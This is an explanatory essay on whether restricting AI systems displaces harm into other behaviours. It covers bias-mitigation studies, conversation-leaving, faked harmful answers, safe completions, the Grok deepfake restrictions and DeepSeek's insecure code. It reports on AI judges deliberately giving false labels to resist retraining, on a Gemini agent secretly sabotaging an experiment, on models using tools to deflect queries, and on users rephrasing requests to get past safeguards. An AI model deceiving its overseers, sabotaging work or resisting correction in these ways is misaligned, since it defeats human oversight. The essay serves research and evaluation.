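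Hofmann and colleagues suggest there was no transfer because developers know about open racism and train against it, while the common human-feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Newer models still have the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, and all of them rated texts in African American English as less professional and their writers as less educated.

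Training aimed directly at dialect bias helps, though perhaps only in the format the researchers target. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026) trained models to treat the two dialects alike. The bias shrank for some traits when a model judged one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently when the model compared two tweets side by side. This matters for hiring because a recruiter would want such a model to compare applicants.

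### Displacement or general damage?

Other researchers reduce bias about one category, such as gender, and check how bias about other categories changes. This is closer to the economists' question, since the restriction is narrow and the researchers measure several alternatives. The most discouraging results are from *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, by Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025). They applied four techniques to ten models, targeting bias about race, religion, gender and profession in turn, and measured all four categories after each of the 160 runs.

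The targeted category improved significantly in 20.6% of the runs (about 33 of 160). Of the 480 measurements on untargeted categories, 31.5% (about 151) became significantly worse. The score does not measure bias alone, so these results do not by themselves show that reducing one bias usually increases another.

The test, StereoSet, gives a model an opening sentence and three ways to continue. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", for example, one continuation fits a stereotype, another contradicts it, and a third is about dogs. The *coherence* score is the percentage of cases in which the model finds at least one of the two relevant continuations more likely than the irrelevant one. The *stereotype score*, S, is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 means no preference. Chand and colleagues based their headline figures on a combination of the two:

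combined score = coherence × (the smaller of S and 100 − S) / 50

A model with perfect coherence and no preference scores 100. The combined score falls if the model becomes either more biased or worse at language. The following figures are invented.

| Effect on a category that the technique did not target | Coherence | Stereotype score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 96 | 60 | 76.8 |
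| Displacement | 96 | 70 | 57.6 |
| General damage | 72 | 60 | 57.6 |
| General damage that removes the preference | 72 | 50 | 72.0 |

The second and third rows have the same combined score, but the model has become more prejudiced only in the second. In the third, it is exactly as prejudiced as before but often picks the sentence about dogs. *General damage* is a loss of ability that affects a model's output broadly, whatever the restriction was aimed at. A developer who finds general damage needs a gentler technique, while one who finds displacement has to deal with the second bias too.

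The last row shows the opposite error. A model too damaged to tell the sentences apart will choose between them at random, which gives a perfect stereotype score of 50. Damage can look like an improvement when researchers measure only bias. Similarly, a model that has lost the ability to use its tools can look safer in safety tests on tool calls.

Results for the targeted bias can help distinguish displacement from damage. In displacement, the targeted bias falls while another rises, but damage usually worsens the combined score in both categories. When Chand and colleagues targeted bias about professions, the combined score for professions fell by an average of 3.16 points. When they targeted race, it fell by 3.20 points for professions and 1.70 for race. The score for professions fell about equally whether or not they were the target, which is hard to explain as bias moving from one category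 to another. Coherence also fell in seven of the ten models, with the largest losses generally in the smaller ones.

Many of the runs also failed to reduce the bias they targeted. One technique gave the model written instructions to avoid the bias, and two others subtracted a pattern linked to it from the model's activations. These three lowered the stereotype score for the targeted category in only 35% to 45% of their runs, whereas a technique with no effect would do so about half the time by chance. The fourth, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's weights and lowered the score in 72.5% of its runs. A technique that doesn't reduce the targeted bias can't displace it into other categories, just as a wage floor below what firms already pay doesn't push them to adjust elsewhere.

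Chand and colleagues also plotted the stereotype scores without the coherence scores. In a sizeable cluster of runs, stereotyping fell in the targeted category and rose elsewhere. These runs are the study's best candidates for displacement rather than damage, although some of the rises may be noise. Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations, but the test had only 78 examples about religion, so a single changed answer moves that score by 1.3 points.

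Chand and colleagues argue that a model's representations of race, religion, gender and profession overlap, so changing one disturbs the others. This is plausible, but the overlap does not determine whether reducing one bias increases or reduces the others.

### When reducing one bias reduces others

An earlier study found mostly that. In *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024) left the main model's weights alone and adjusted its choice of each word. They trained one small model on stereotyped sentences and another on sentences that reversed the stereotypes, then combined all three:

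new probability ∝ original probability × (probability in the reversed model / probability in the stereotyped model)^α

With α at 1, if a word is twice as likely in the reversed model as in the stereotyped one, its weight doubles before rescaling. Tong and colleagues used the small model GPT-2 to build separate versions for gender, race and religion, and tested each on all three. Bias in the other categories also fell in the great majority of cases, with gender as an exception.

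The method sometimes made the model worse at language. In the larger Llama 3.2 3B, the version for race lowered the stereotype score for race from 63.9 to 51.4, but coherence also fell from 92.2 to 88.3. The version for religion lowered coherence from 92.2 to 84.9. At least for race, the loss of coherence is much too small for damage to the model to explain all of the improvement in bias, but each result comes from a single run.

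More recent work has repeated the basic finding with other methods. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reduced gender and race bias in small models such as BERT. Scores for nationality, religion, physical appearance and socioeconomic status also shifted, which the researchers interpret as improvement. Over the whole test, BERT's stereotype score fell from 60.5 to 51.9, where 50 is neutral. TinyBERT's fell from 58.2 to 46.2, which is closer to neutral but shows a slight preference in the opposite direction.

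A larger before-and-after test produced a more mixed result. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models to avoid gender bias and then tested them for bias in nine categories, with transgender identity as a separate group. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. In one story, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who would be a bad teacher. In the *ambiguous* version, the story doesn't settle this, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. In the other version, the story gives a reason, such as poor reviews, so the correct answer is one of the teachers.

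Overall accuracy rose in every category for all three models, by an average of 14.5 percentage points in Mistral 7B, 7.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 in Qwen 2.5 7B. But on the ambiguous questions alone, accuracy fell significantly for physical appearance in all three. In Llama 3.1 8B, it also fell for sexual orientation and disability.

That decline is among the better evidence for harm outside a restriction's target, because it appeared in three different models and their general accuracy improved, which makes broad damage unlikely. It may not be a rise in prejudice, though. Paraschou and colleagues measured accuracy, so naming the stereotyped person and naming the other person counted as equally wrong. The training also included questions where the right answer was a person, and accuracy rose most on questions of that kind. The models may have started naming someone too often in stories about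 appearance, without favouring the stereotyped person more than before.

Some of Mistral 7B's improvement came from learning the test's format. Before the training, it often failed to reply with a single letter, as the test required, and its rate of valid replies then rose by between about 4 and 11 percentage points across the other categories. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this effect from what the models learned about fairness, because the training and test questions came from the same collection.

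The strongest recent evidence that reducing one bias can also reduce others comes from *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers taught models procedures that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one procedure, the model identifies a stereotype, considers why it may be wrong, and replaces it with a judgement based on evidence. When the researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B using only examples about gender, bias also fell by up to 14.8% in categories the examples did not cover. All five procedures reduced bias in those categories.

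Raj and colleagues also tested the models' reasoning, which can reveal general damage that a bias score would miss. Their methods largely preserved accuracy on science and common-sense questions. Some competing methods, including BiasEdit on two of the three models, reduced bias to a similarly low level but made reasoning much less accurate. Raj and colleagues suggest that such methods may lead a model to give vague answers or refuse, which avoids stereotypes but also leaves ordinary questions unanswered.

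It is less clear what the model learned. In the main comparisons, training alone reduced bias only modestly, and the largest reductions came when the model reviewed its first answer and revised it using one of the procedures. Most of the tests were multiple choice or compared sentences, and Raj and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the models process social information differently or have become better at producing answers that score well. They did not test the models as agents, where a biased model could reject an application or deny a loan as well as describe someone unfairly.

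## Experiments on what takes the place of a refusal

Models can decline in ways other than writing that they can't help. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts models' responses to harmful requests. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partly 4% of the time. When they didn't comply, they gave an ethical reason 70% of the time and refused without giving any reason 23% of the time. A model can also end the conversation, give a deliberately wrong answer, or answer too generally to be dangerous.

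The experiments on tool calls and bias mostly measured what else changes when a model refuses more. The reverse question is what a model does when refusing becomes harder or less suitable. If another behaviour substitutes for refusal, it should then become more common on the same requests. But the two may just coexist, or rise and fall together because both depend on the model recognising that a request is harmful.

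### Leaving a conversation

Some developers let a model end a conversation, partly as a precaution in case AI models have interests that deserve protection. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as able to do this only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user, and never when someone is in a mental health crisis. Because Claude Opus 4 may leave only after other ways of declining have failed, usage records would show leaving alongside those other ways of declining, whatever the model's own tendencies.

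Ensign and colleagues gave models a freer choice about whether to continue a conversation, and compared three ways of offering it. The model could choose to stop by calling a tool, by writing a set phrase, or by answering a question inserted after one of its replies. They also told the model in the instructions that its choice would not affect the conversation.

The researchers estimated how often models would leave real conversations, using two public collections of people's chats with OpenAI's models. They had three open models respond to each user message in turn and counted the conversations that a model chose to leave at any point. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the method.

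These figures are probably too high. The earlier replies in each conversation came from another model, and in a separate test, borrowed replies raised leaving rates up to fourfold. The inserted question also produced false exits. A model that had been translating text for a user sometimes treated the question as more text to translate. About 22% of the exits the researchers examined were false. After correcting for both problems, they estimate a real-world rate of 0.06% to 7%. The estimate is rough because the correction for borrowed replies is a maximum and comes from different data.

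Ensign and colleagues built a test set called BailBench to compare models. It has 1,630 single-message requests, ten for each of 163 situations. Of the requests, 1,460 concern harm, and the rest cover things like disgusting topics and appeals to the model's feelings. The median leaving rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. Because each request is a single message, BailBench doesn't test cases where users keep insisting or become abusive, which may be the cases where leaving matters most.

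A model's choice to leave can also depend on details as trivial as the order of the options. One small model, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, left after 59% of a set of harmless prompts when the question listed leaving first, and after 11% when it listed continuing first.

### What happened to leaving when refusals fell

Ensign and colleagues tested three altered versions of Qwen3-8B that refused much less than the original. With some methods of leaving, the rate of leaving without refusing rose from 3% to as much as 31%. Much of this rise could come from how they calculated the rate, although it looks like substitution.

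A model that uses the tool or the set phrase may write nothing else, so there is no reply to classify as a refusal. The researchers therefore measured refusals in separate runs, where the model had no option to leave, and combined the two rates for each prompt:

leaving without refusing ≈ (1 − refusal rate) × leaving rate

They then averaged the results over all prompts. If refusals fall, the first factor rises, and so does the result, even if the model leaves no more often than before. The following figures are invented.

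| One harmful prompt | Refusal rate | Leaving rate | Calculated rate of leaving without refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 30% | 3% |
| Altered model, leaving unchanged | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Altered model, leaving halved | 0% | 15% | 15% |

In the last row, the model leaves half as often as before, yet the calculated rate is five times higher.

The formula also assumes that refusing and leaving are unrelated on any given prompt, but a test of substitution needs to measure whether they are related. If a model refuses a request half the time and leaves half the time, the formula gives a 25% chance that it leaves without refusing. The true figure would be 50% if the model left whenever it did not refuse, and zero if it left only when it also refused.

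Some real increase in leaving is still plausible. The first factor cannot exceed 1, so a calculated rate of 31% means that the altered model left at least 31% of the time. That is far above the median of 3.9% for open models, although the original Qwen3-8B may not have been near the median. The leaving rates before and after the alteration, without the refusal factor, would be much better evidence than the product.

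When the researchers used the inserted question instead, two of the three altered models left less often. The formula cannot explain this, because fewer refusals would raise its result. Ensign and colleagues suggest that the alteration removed some of the tendency to leave along with the tendency to refuse, since many of the same requests prompt both. If so, refusing and leaving are closer to complements than substitutes.

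Ensign and colleagues also used jailbreaks, which are prompts that persuade a model to ignore its safeguards. With jailbreaks, the calculated rate of leaving without refusing rose from 0–2% to as much as 34%. The formula is one problem with this result. Another is that a jailbreak adds a strange and often hostile message to the conversation, and the researchers had already found that models sometimes leave when they receive one. The model might have been reacting to the jailbreak itself rather than looking for another way to decline.

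Across many models, how often a model refused on BailBench did not predict how often it left the conversation. The statistical tests were inconclusive, so this is not evidence that the two are independent. Even a clear relationship would have been hard to interpret, because models differ in many other ways.

Two incidental observations are more suggestive, although both are anecdotes about one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One control gave the model a tool that only produced a random word. The model used this tool to avoid answering, in place of a refusal, and wrote in its reasoning that this would "deflect the query". In other cases the model called the leaving tool and, when the conversation continued, called it again, sometimes more than ten times, before doing what the user had asked rather than refusing.

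### False answers

A model can also appear to comply with a harmful request by giving an answer that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors that make it harmless in practice. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some leading models prefer this to refusing, even when they are free to refuse.

The researchers had models choose between faking an answer, refusing and complying, to separate their willingness to fake from their skill at it. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, they told each model that it could not be honest, helpful and harmless all at once, and showed it an example of each option before it chose. Among the more than 80 models tested, Grok-3 almost never chose to fake an answer, whereas Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 often did. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes but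 were not clearly more willing to write them. The correlation between capability and willingness was 0.21 across 41 models, which could easily be due to chance.

Panfilov and colleagues found no apparent cause for the preference. The type of training, whether the model reasons before answering, and a general tendency to lie all failed to explain it. Refusal was one of the three options, and the models that faked an answer did not choose it. The format allows only one choice, so a model that fakes more must refuse or comply less. The experiment therefore shows that models may fake an answer instead of refusing, but not that restricting refusals increases false answers.

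False answers also make safety tests less reliable. In a separate experiment, the researchers told models to write flawed answers that looked harmful instead of refusing. These answers fooled every automated judge that relied on the text alone, so a test could record a successful attack when the user received nothing useful. Anyone measuring displacement would have the same problem, because a model could refuse less and appear to comply more while still giving no real help.

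Panfilov and colleagues detected the fake answers using the models' activations. Papernotes reports that their detector flagged over 99% of the fake answers from three models with about 32 billion parameters each, and fewer than 5% of ordinary answers. This result may not hold for other kinds of lie. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog cites earlier work in which lie detectors failed to generalise from one type of lie to another.

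*DeflectBench* (2026) found a milder version of the behaviour without asking models to choose a strategy. It tests whether models will write specific kinds of misleading argument on request. Two of the four models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, refused most requests, and in about half the cases where they complied, they wrote a different kind of fallacy from the one requested. They might have been declining quietly, or been bad at a task they rarely perform. Either way, the models that refused most also departed from the request, so there is no sign that one behaviour replaced the other.

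### When declining becomes easier

The most direct test of substitution varied how easily a model could decline. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked models to judge transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. Each judge had to label a transcript as compliant or non-compliant with the operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant", but the prompt included a warning that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models out of such behaviour.

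Many Claude models gave the wrong label. In some cases they wrote in their reasoning that the other model had refused, but that a truthful label would help train away good behaviour. Lynch and colleagues then added a third option, declining to label. In a separate version, they kept the two labels but defined "non-compliant" to explicitly include ethical refusals.

| Judge | Wrong label, two options | Wrong label, with an option to decline | No usable label, two options and stricter definition |
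|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 4.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 16.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 26.7% | 37.8% |

The transcripts were the same throughout, so the requests cannot explain the differences. For Mythos Preview, declining and mislabelling were substitutes. When it had a convenient way to decline, it almost stopped giving false labels. When the stricter definition made a false label harder to justify, its false labels fell to 6.7%, and most of its responses contained no usable label, usually because it refused to give one. Opus 4.8 instead gave the correct label 92.2% of the time under the same definition.

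The rate of false labels also depended on the stated consequence of the label. When the prompt instead warned that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used to discourage the behaviour, Mythos Preview's false labels fell from 85.6% to 16.7%, and Opus 4.8's fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. A missing cue cannot easily explain this drop, because the judges had recognised the refusal and their answers changed with the stated consequence. This is one of the few results that resemble a firm pursuing the same objective by other means.

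The comparison has limits. The judges could still refuse under the two-option prompt, although its demand for exactly one label made refusing awkward. Adding the third option also signalled that declining was acceptable, which may have mattered as much as making it easier. Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and judges from other companies gave far fewer false labels. With two options, GPT-5.5 gave false labels 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%.

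In another of their simulations, Gemini played a research agent that had objected in writing to an experiment. The project's leader then restricted its right to post messages. Gemini secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in another eight. In one run, it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team and that it should act subtly instead. This looks like a shift from written objections to actions, but showing that the restriction caused the sabotage would require a comparison with runs in which Gemini kept its posting rights. Gemini could also still have refused to continue, and in 12 of the runs it mentioned that the situation might be a test.

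### Safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI described a method that deliberately replaces many refusals with partial answers. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model either to comply or to refuse makes its response depend too heavily on the user's apparent intent. They gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical information about igniting a material used in fireworks, one of which sounded slightly more suspicious. The model refused that one and answered the other in full.

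Requests like this are *dual-use*, meaning that the answer has both legitimate and harmful uses. Refusing every such request would frustrate people with good reasons to ask, but some people would use a full answer to cause harm. A *safe completion* gives as much help as OpenAI's rules allow while leaving out dangerous details. For example, the model may give a broad overview of well-known tactics when asked about the methods of car thieves. It is still supposed to refuse when a user states an intention to cause harm.

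The training first shows the model examples of full answers, partial answers and refusals that suggest alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each response on helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both between 0 and 1:

reward = h × s

An answer that seriously breaks the rules has a safety score of zero and gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because it is unhelpful. Suggesting a safe alternative also counts as helpful. The invented scores below show how the reward might differ across five responses to one dual-use question.

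| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with a few risky details | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Overview only | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Under the older approach, the model had to choose between a full answer and a refusal. It can now also adjust how much it reveals, so the level of detail has become a margin in the economists' sense. Yuan and colleagues expect a model to turn to indirect help when a full answer would be penalised. This substitution is intended, and it resembles the case of the employer who bans phone calls and gets more work in return, because training rewards an acceptable use of the freed effort.

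The table also shows a risk of multiplying the scores, which is that extra helpfulness can make up for a minor breach of the rules. As a result, the overview with risky details earns slightly more than the safe one. If its safety score were 0.6 instead of 0.7, its reward would be 0.48 and the safe overview would earn more, so the result depends on how heavily the scoring penalises small violations.

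Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. The version trained to give safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious prompts also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and general safety advice 2. The gain confirms that the model replaced bare refusals with something else, but it does not show that users got what they wanted.

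OpenAI used safe completions in GPT-5. The reasoning version of GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. But GPT-5 was also newer and more capable than o3 and differed from it in many other ways. In the controlled comparison on biology, the two versions were equally safe, and the one with safe completions was more helpful by about half a point.

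A fall in the severity of unsafe answers can also mislead. If four of a model's ten unsafe answers are severe and it then gives ten more that are mild, the severe share falls from 40% to 20% without any severe harm being prevented. The reward could produce this kind of shift. In the controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues found slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity, and they think the additional ones were probably mild.

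Human ratings suggest that this was not the whole explanation. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's rules compared responses to 2,000 prompts. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of responses from the version trained on safe completions as safe, compared with 87% from the version trained to refuse. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower. Additional mild failures could not have lowered this share in the same way, because it is a share of all responses. The reviewers also found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

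Safe completions are therefore good evidence of substitution within written answers, in a direction the developer chose. The experiment did not measure tool calls, where a model may not be able to adjust the level of detail as it can when it describes car theft in general terms. For example, a wire transfer either goes through or does not.

Other training can reduce harmful answers without producing useful ones in their place. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models against detectors that read their internal activations. Harmful compliance fell, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses in the versions the researchers selected. Instead, the models changed the subject to something harmless, gave seemingly compliant answers with no usable instructions, or produced disrupted text. Counting only refusals would therefore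 have missed nearly all of the improvement. The number of harmful answers alone would also not have shown how often the models stopped making sense.

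## What happened when deployed systems were restricted

When a company restricts a product people already use, it decides what to restrict and users decide whether to go elsewhere. Both have their own goals and can choose again after the change, so economic reasoning applies to them directly, even if it doesn't apply to the model.

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a well-documented example. People could use its image tools on several *surfaces*, meaning places where a company offers the same system. They could mention the Grok account in a post on the social network X, and it would reply publicly with an image. They could also use an edit button on X, or a separate app and website. All of these produce images, so a user who switches between them changes surface but not channel.

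### The restrictions of January 2026

In late December 2025, X users began asking the Grok account to undress people, mostly women, in photographs. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 41% of them sexualised images of women.

On 9 January, xAI limited the account's image generation to paying users. The standalone app still made images for free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). TechSpot reported that free users could also still edit images on X, through the desktop site or by long-pressing a picture in the app.

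On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. Matthews (2026) reports that in tests the next day, Washington Times staff could still alter images using X's edit button on a free account, and that Paul Bouchaud of the non-profit AI Forensics said his team could generate nudity on Grok.com "in ways that Grok on X cannot".

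| Surface | After 9 January | After 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Grok account's public replies on X | Paying users only | Paying users only, with a block on putting real people in revealing clothing |
| Edit button on X | Open to free users | Still open to free users in tests on 15 January |
| Separate app and website | Open to free users | Absent from X's announcement, and still producing nudity in tests |

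People were already making explicit images on the separate site before the first restriction, so this sequence alone does not show displacement. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content there in August 2025. On 7 January, two days before the paywall, AI Forensics and the magazine Wired reported that the site could produce fully explicit pornography. The later tests therefore show that the restriction did not cover the site. Showing displacement would require evidence that the site produced more explicit images after the restriction than before.

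### Who counted the images

AI Forensics counted the Grok account's images before and after the first restriction. In its sample of about 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, 53% showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%.

That is a large improvement on the restricted surface, but its cause is uncertain. The second count came just as X was announcing its new block, so X may already have switched it on, or users may have become more cautious after the public outcry. The paywall had also changed who was asking, raising verified users' share of the images from 22% to virtually all.

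The number of images showing minimal attire probably fell even more than their share did. If verified users kept making images at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, the account would have produced 22 images after the paywall for every 100 before it. The number showing minimal attire would have fallen from 53 to about 2. The account's images cannot show whether the users behind the other 51 or so gave up, pressed the edit button, opened the separate app or went to another company.

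AI Forensics examined the separate service only later. In about 2,000 conversations with Grok, apparently from outside X, the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. There is no earlier sample from the same place, so it is unclear whether sexual content rose, fell or stayed the same. The share of sexual content is also the wrong measure, because a site where almost everything is sexual could double its output without changing that share.

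The most careful count came later and again covered only public replies on X. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged likely cases and a person checked each one. In 1,526 conversations (3.05%), a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received it. The figure was 2.94% after excluding users who presented themselves as the person in the picture.

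| Count | Period | Surface | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Nine days from late December | Public replies on X | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Public replies on X | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Public replies on X | People in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| AI Forensics | Reported 20 January | Apparently outside X | Nudity or sexual activity | "Overwhelming majority" |
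| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Public replies on X | Sexualised images of real people, made on request | About 3% |

The table does not establish a decline from 53% to 3%, because the definitions behind the two figures differ too much. A swimwear advertisement would count as minimal attire but would not meet the definition used by Fontana and colleagues. They also say that they cannot tell whether the problem grew or shrank. Only AI Forensics' two counts use the same measure on the same surface, and no count in the table covers the separate service before the restriction.

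### Rewording the request

Some users stayed on X and changed what they asked for. TechSpot reports a finding by The Verge that people in the UK could often get around the January block by rephrasing their requests. Fontana and colleagues cite Lefkowitz's (2026) audit of 43 incidents, which identified substitute terms that users chose to get past the safeguards.

Their own results fit this account but do not establish it. In December, a typical request was to put a woman in a bikini, the example X used when it announced its block. In February and March, requests specifically for swimwear made up 5.2% of the confirmed cases, while 54.1% involved a sexualised outfit of some kind, such as a bunny suit. Users may have switched from bikinis to costumes. But the study counted only requests that Grok fulfilled, so a working block on bikinis would produce the same pattern even if nobody had changed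 their requests.

The confirmed cases that remained came from 839 users, and the nine most active were responsible for about a fifth of them. A paywall is unlikely to deter such active users, and it does not restrict those who already pay. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), Ashley St. Clair, whose photographs users had altered, said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

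### What changed later in 2026

Reports of the same problem continued after the January limits. In June, Wired found that people had used Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, to make sexualised images and videos of famous women. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a summary in Ukrainian, adds that users were replacing direct requests with veiled descriptions, and that some of the material disappeared after Wired asked about it. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

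The company increasingly put the responsibility on users. In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In a statement quoted in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), X replied that users had deliberately got around its safeguards and that it had tightened Grok Imagine's protections, which it said are "designed to refuse any request" for explicit images of minors or real people.

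If that works, the company has extended its restriction well beyond the public replies where it began. Virginia disputes how well it works. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state's investigators got inconsistent results shortly before Virginia filed its lawsuit. The courts have not yet ruled on either state's claims.

Regulators have reached few conclusions. According to InternetUA, Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked, and published preliminary findings that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building in safeguards from the start. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January and narrowed it on 14 October to illegal content and the handling of complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) contains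 no finding yet that X broke the law. The European Commission had not decided its case by early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

Ofcom announced in February that it would directly test X and the version of Grok on X during that month and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. It had already determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. The planned tests could therefore help show what X's safeguards do, but not whether people had taken their requests to the separate site.

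### Why a company might restrict one surface first

AI Forensics argues that the EU's Digital Services Act applied to X but not to Grok's own website and apps, so the company could keep a capability where the rules were weaker, which it calls "regulatory arbitrage". Journalists and victims could also see the images in the public replies on X. A firm that wanted to reduce its legal and reputational risks while losing as little business as possible would restrict those replies first.

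The timing is consistent with this but does not establish the motive. xAI had offered adult content on the separate site for months before the outcry, so the pressure on X did not cause xAI to offer it there. xAI may have found it quicker to fix X, where the harm was most visible. Staffing may also have contributed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

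Vergnolle also argues that the Act did cover Grok, because Grok was part of X's service or a related system. X should therefore have assessed it, yet none of X's three annual risk reports did. If the Commission agrees, a company would have less to gain from restricting one surface and leaving another open.

### Whether users went elsewhere

The paywall raised the price of one surface and left close alternatives free, so an economist would expect some users to switch. How many would depend on how well the alternatives served their purpose. Fontana and colleagues point out that making and spreading such an image once meant finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the image privately and then posting it somewhere. The Grok account combined these steps in one public reply, often directly under the victim's post.

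Someone who wanted an explicit picture for private use might therefore have preferred the separate site all along. The site would have been a poorer substitute for anyone who wanted to humiliate a woman in front of her followers, because they would have had to post the result themselves. Even if every user had switched, the harm might have changed, with fewer images under victims' posts and more of them explicit.

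Users could also have left Grok for another company's service, though some leading chatbots would have been better alternatives than others. InternetUA describes ChatGPT and Claude as blocking such requests, while IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Google's Gemini rejected one test request and fulfilled another. Websites built to undress people in photographs were a more obvious alternative.

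Nolan reports a baseline for those websites, from a 24-hour count that the researcher Genevieve Oh made before the paywall. The Grok account posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, while the five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79. If 79 is their combined total, a shift of 1% of Grok's volume to those sites would add about 67 images an hour, an increase of about 85%. Repeating the count after 9 January would therefore be a sensitive test of whether users switched, at least for images that people post publicly. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok entirely on 12 January, so another test would be to compare traffic to the deepfake sites in those two countries with traffic in neighbouring countries.

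Research on an earlier restriction suggests that demand for these images is persistent. Fontana and colleagues cite Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), who studied three forums that people used to make the images and found that a new US law did not suppress the activity. Persistent demand is a condition for displacement, but measuring whether users switched AI services would require counts from both the service they left and the one they joined, and the Grok counts do not cover both.

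### Political restrictions and insecure code

The Grok case concerns users and a company, but tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 raise the possibility that restricting a model's political answers also changed the code it wrote. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025 and has since superseded it. The security company CrowdStrike gave it 50 programming tasks and varied a single line of background, such as who the code was for or where they were based. CrowdStrike used 121 versions of that line and ran each task five times per version. Another AI model scored the code for security flaws.

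CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable when the background line in the prompt contained no political trigger. The figure was 27.2% when the line said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote the code.

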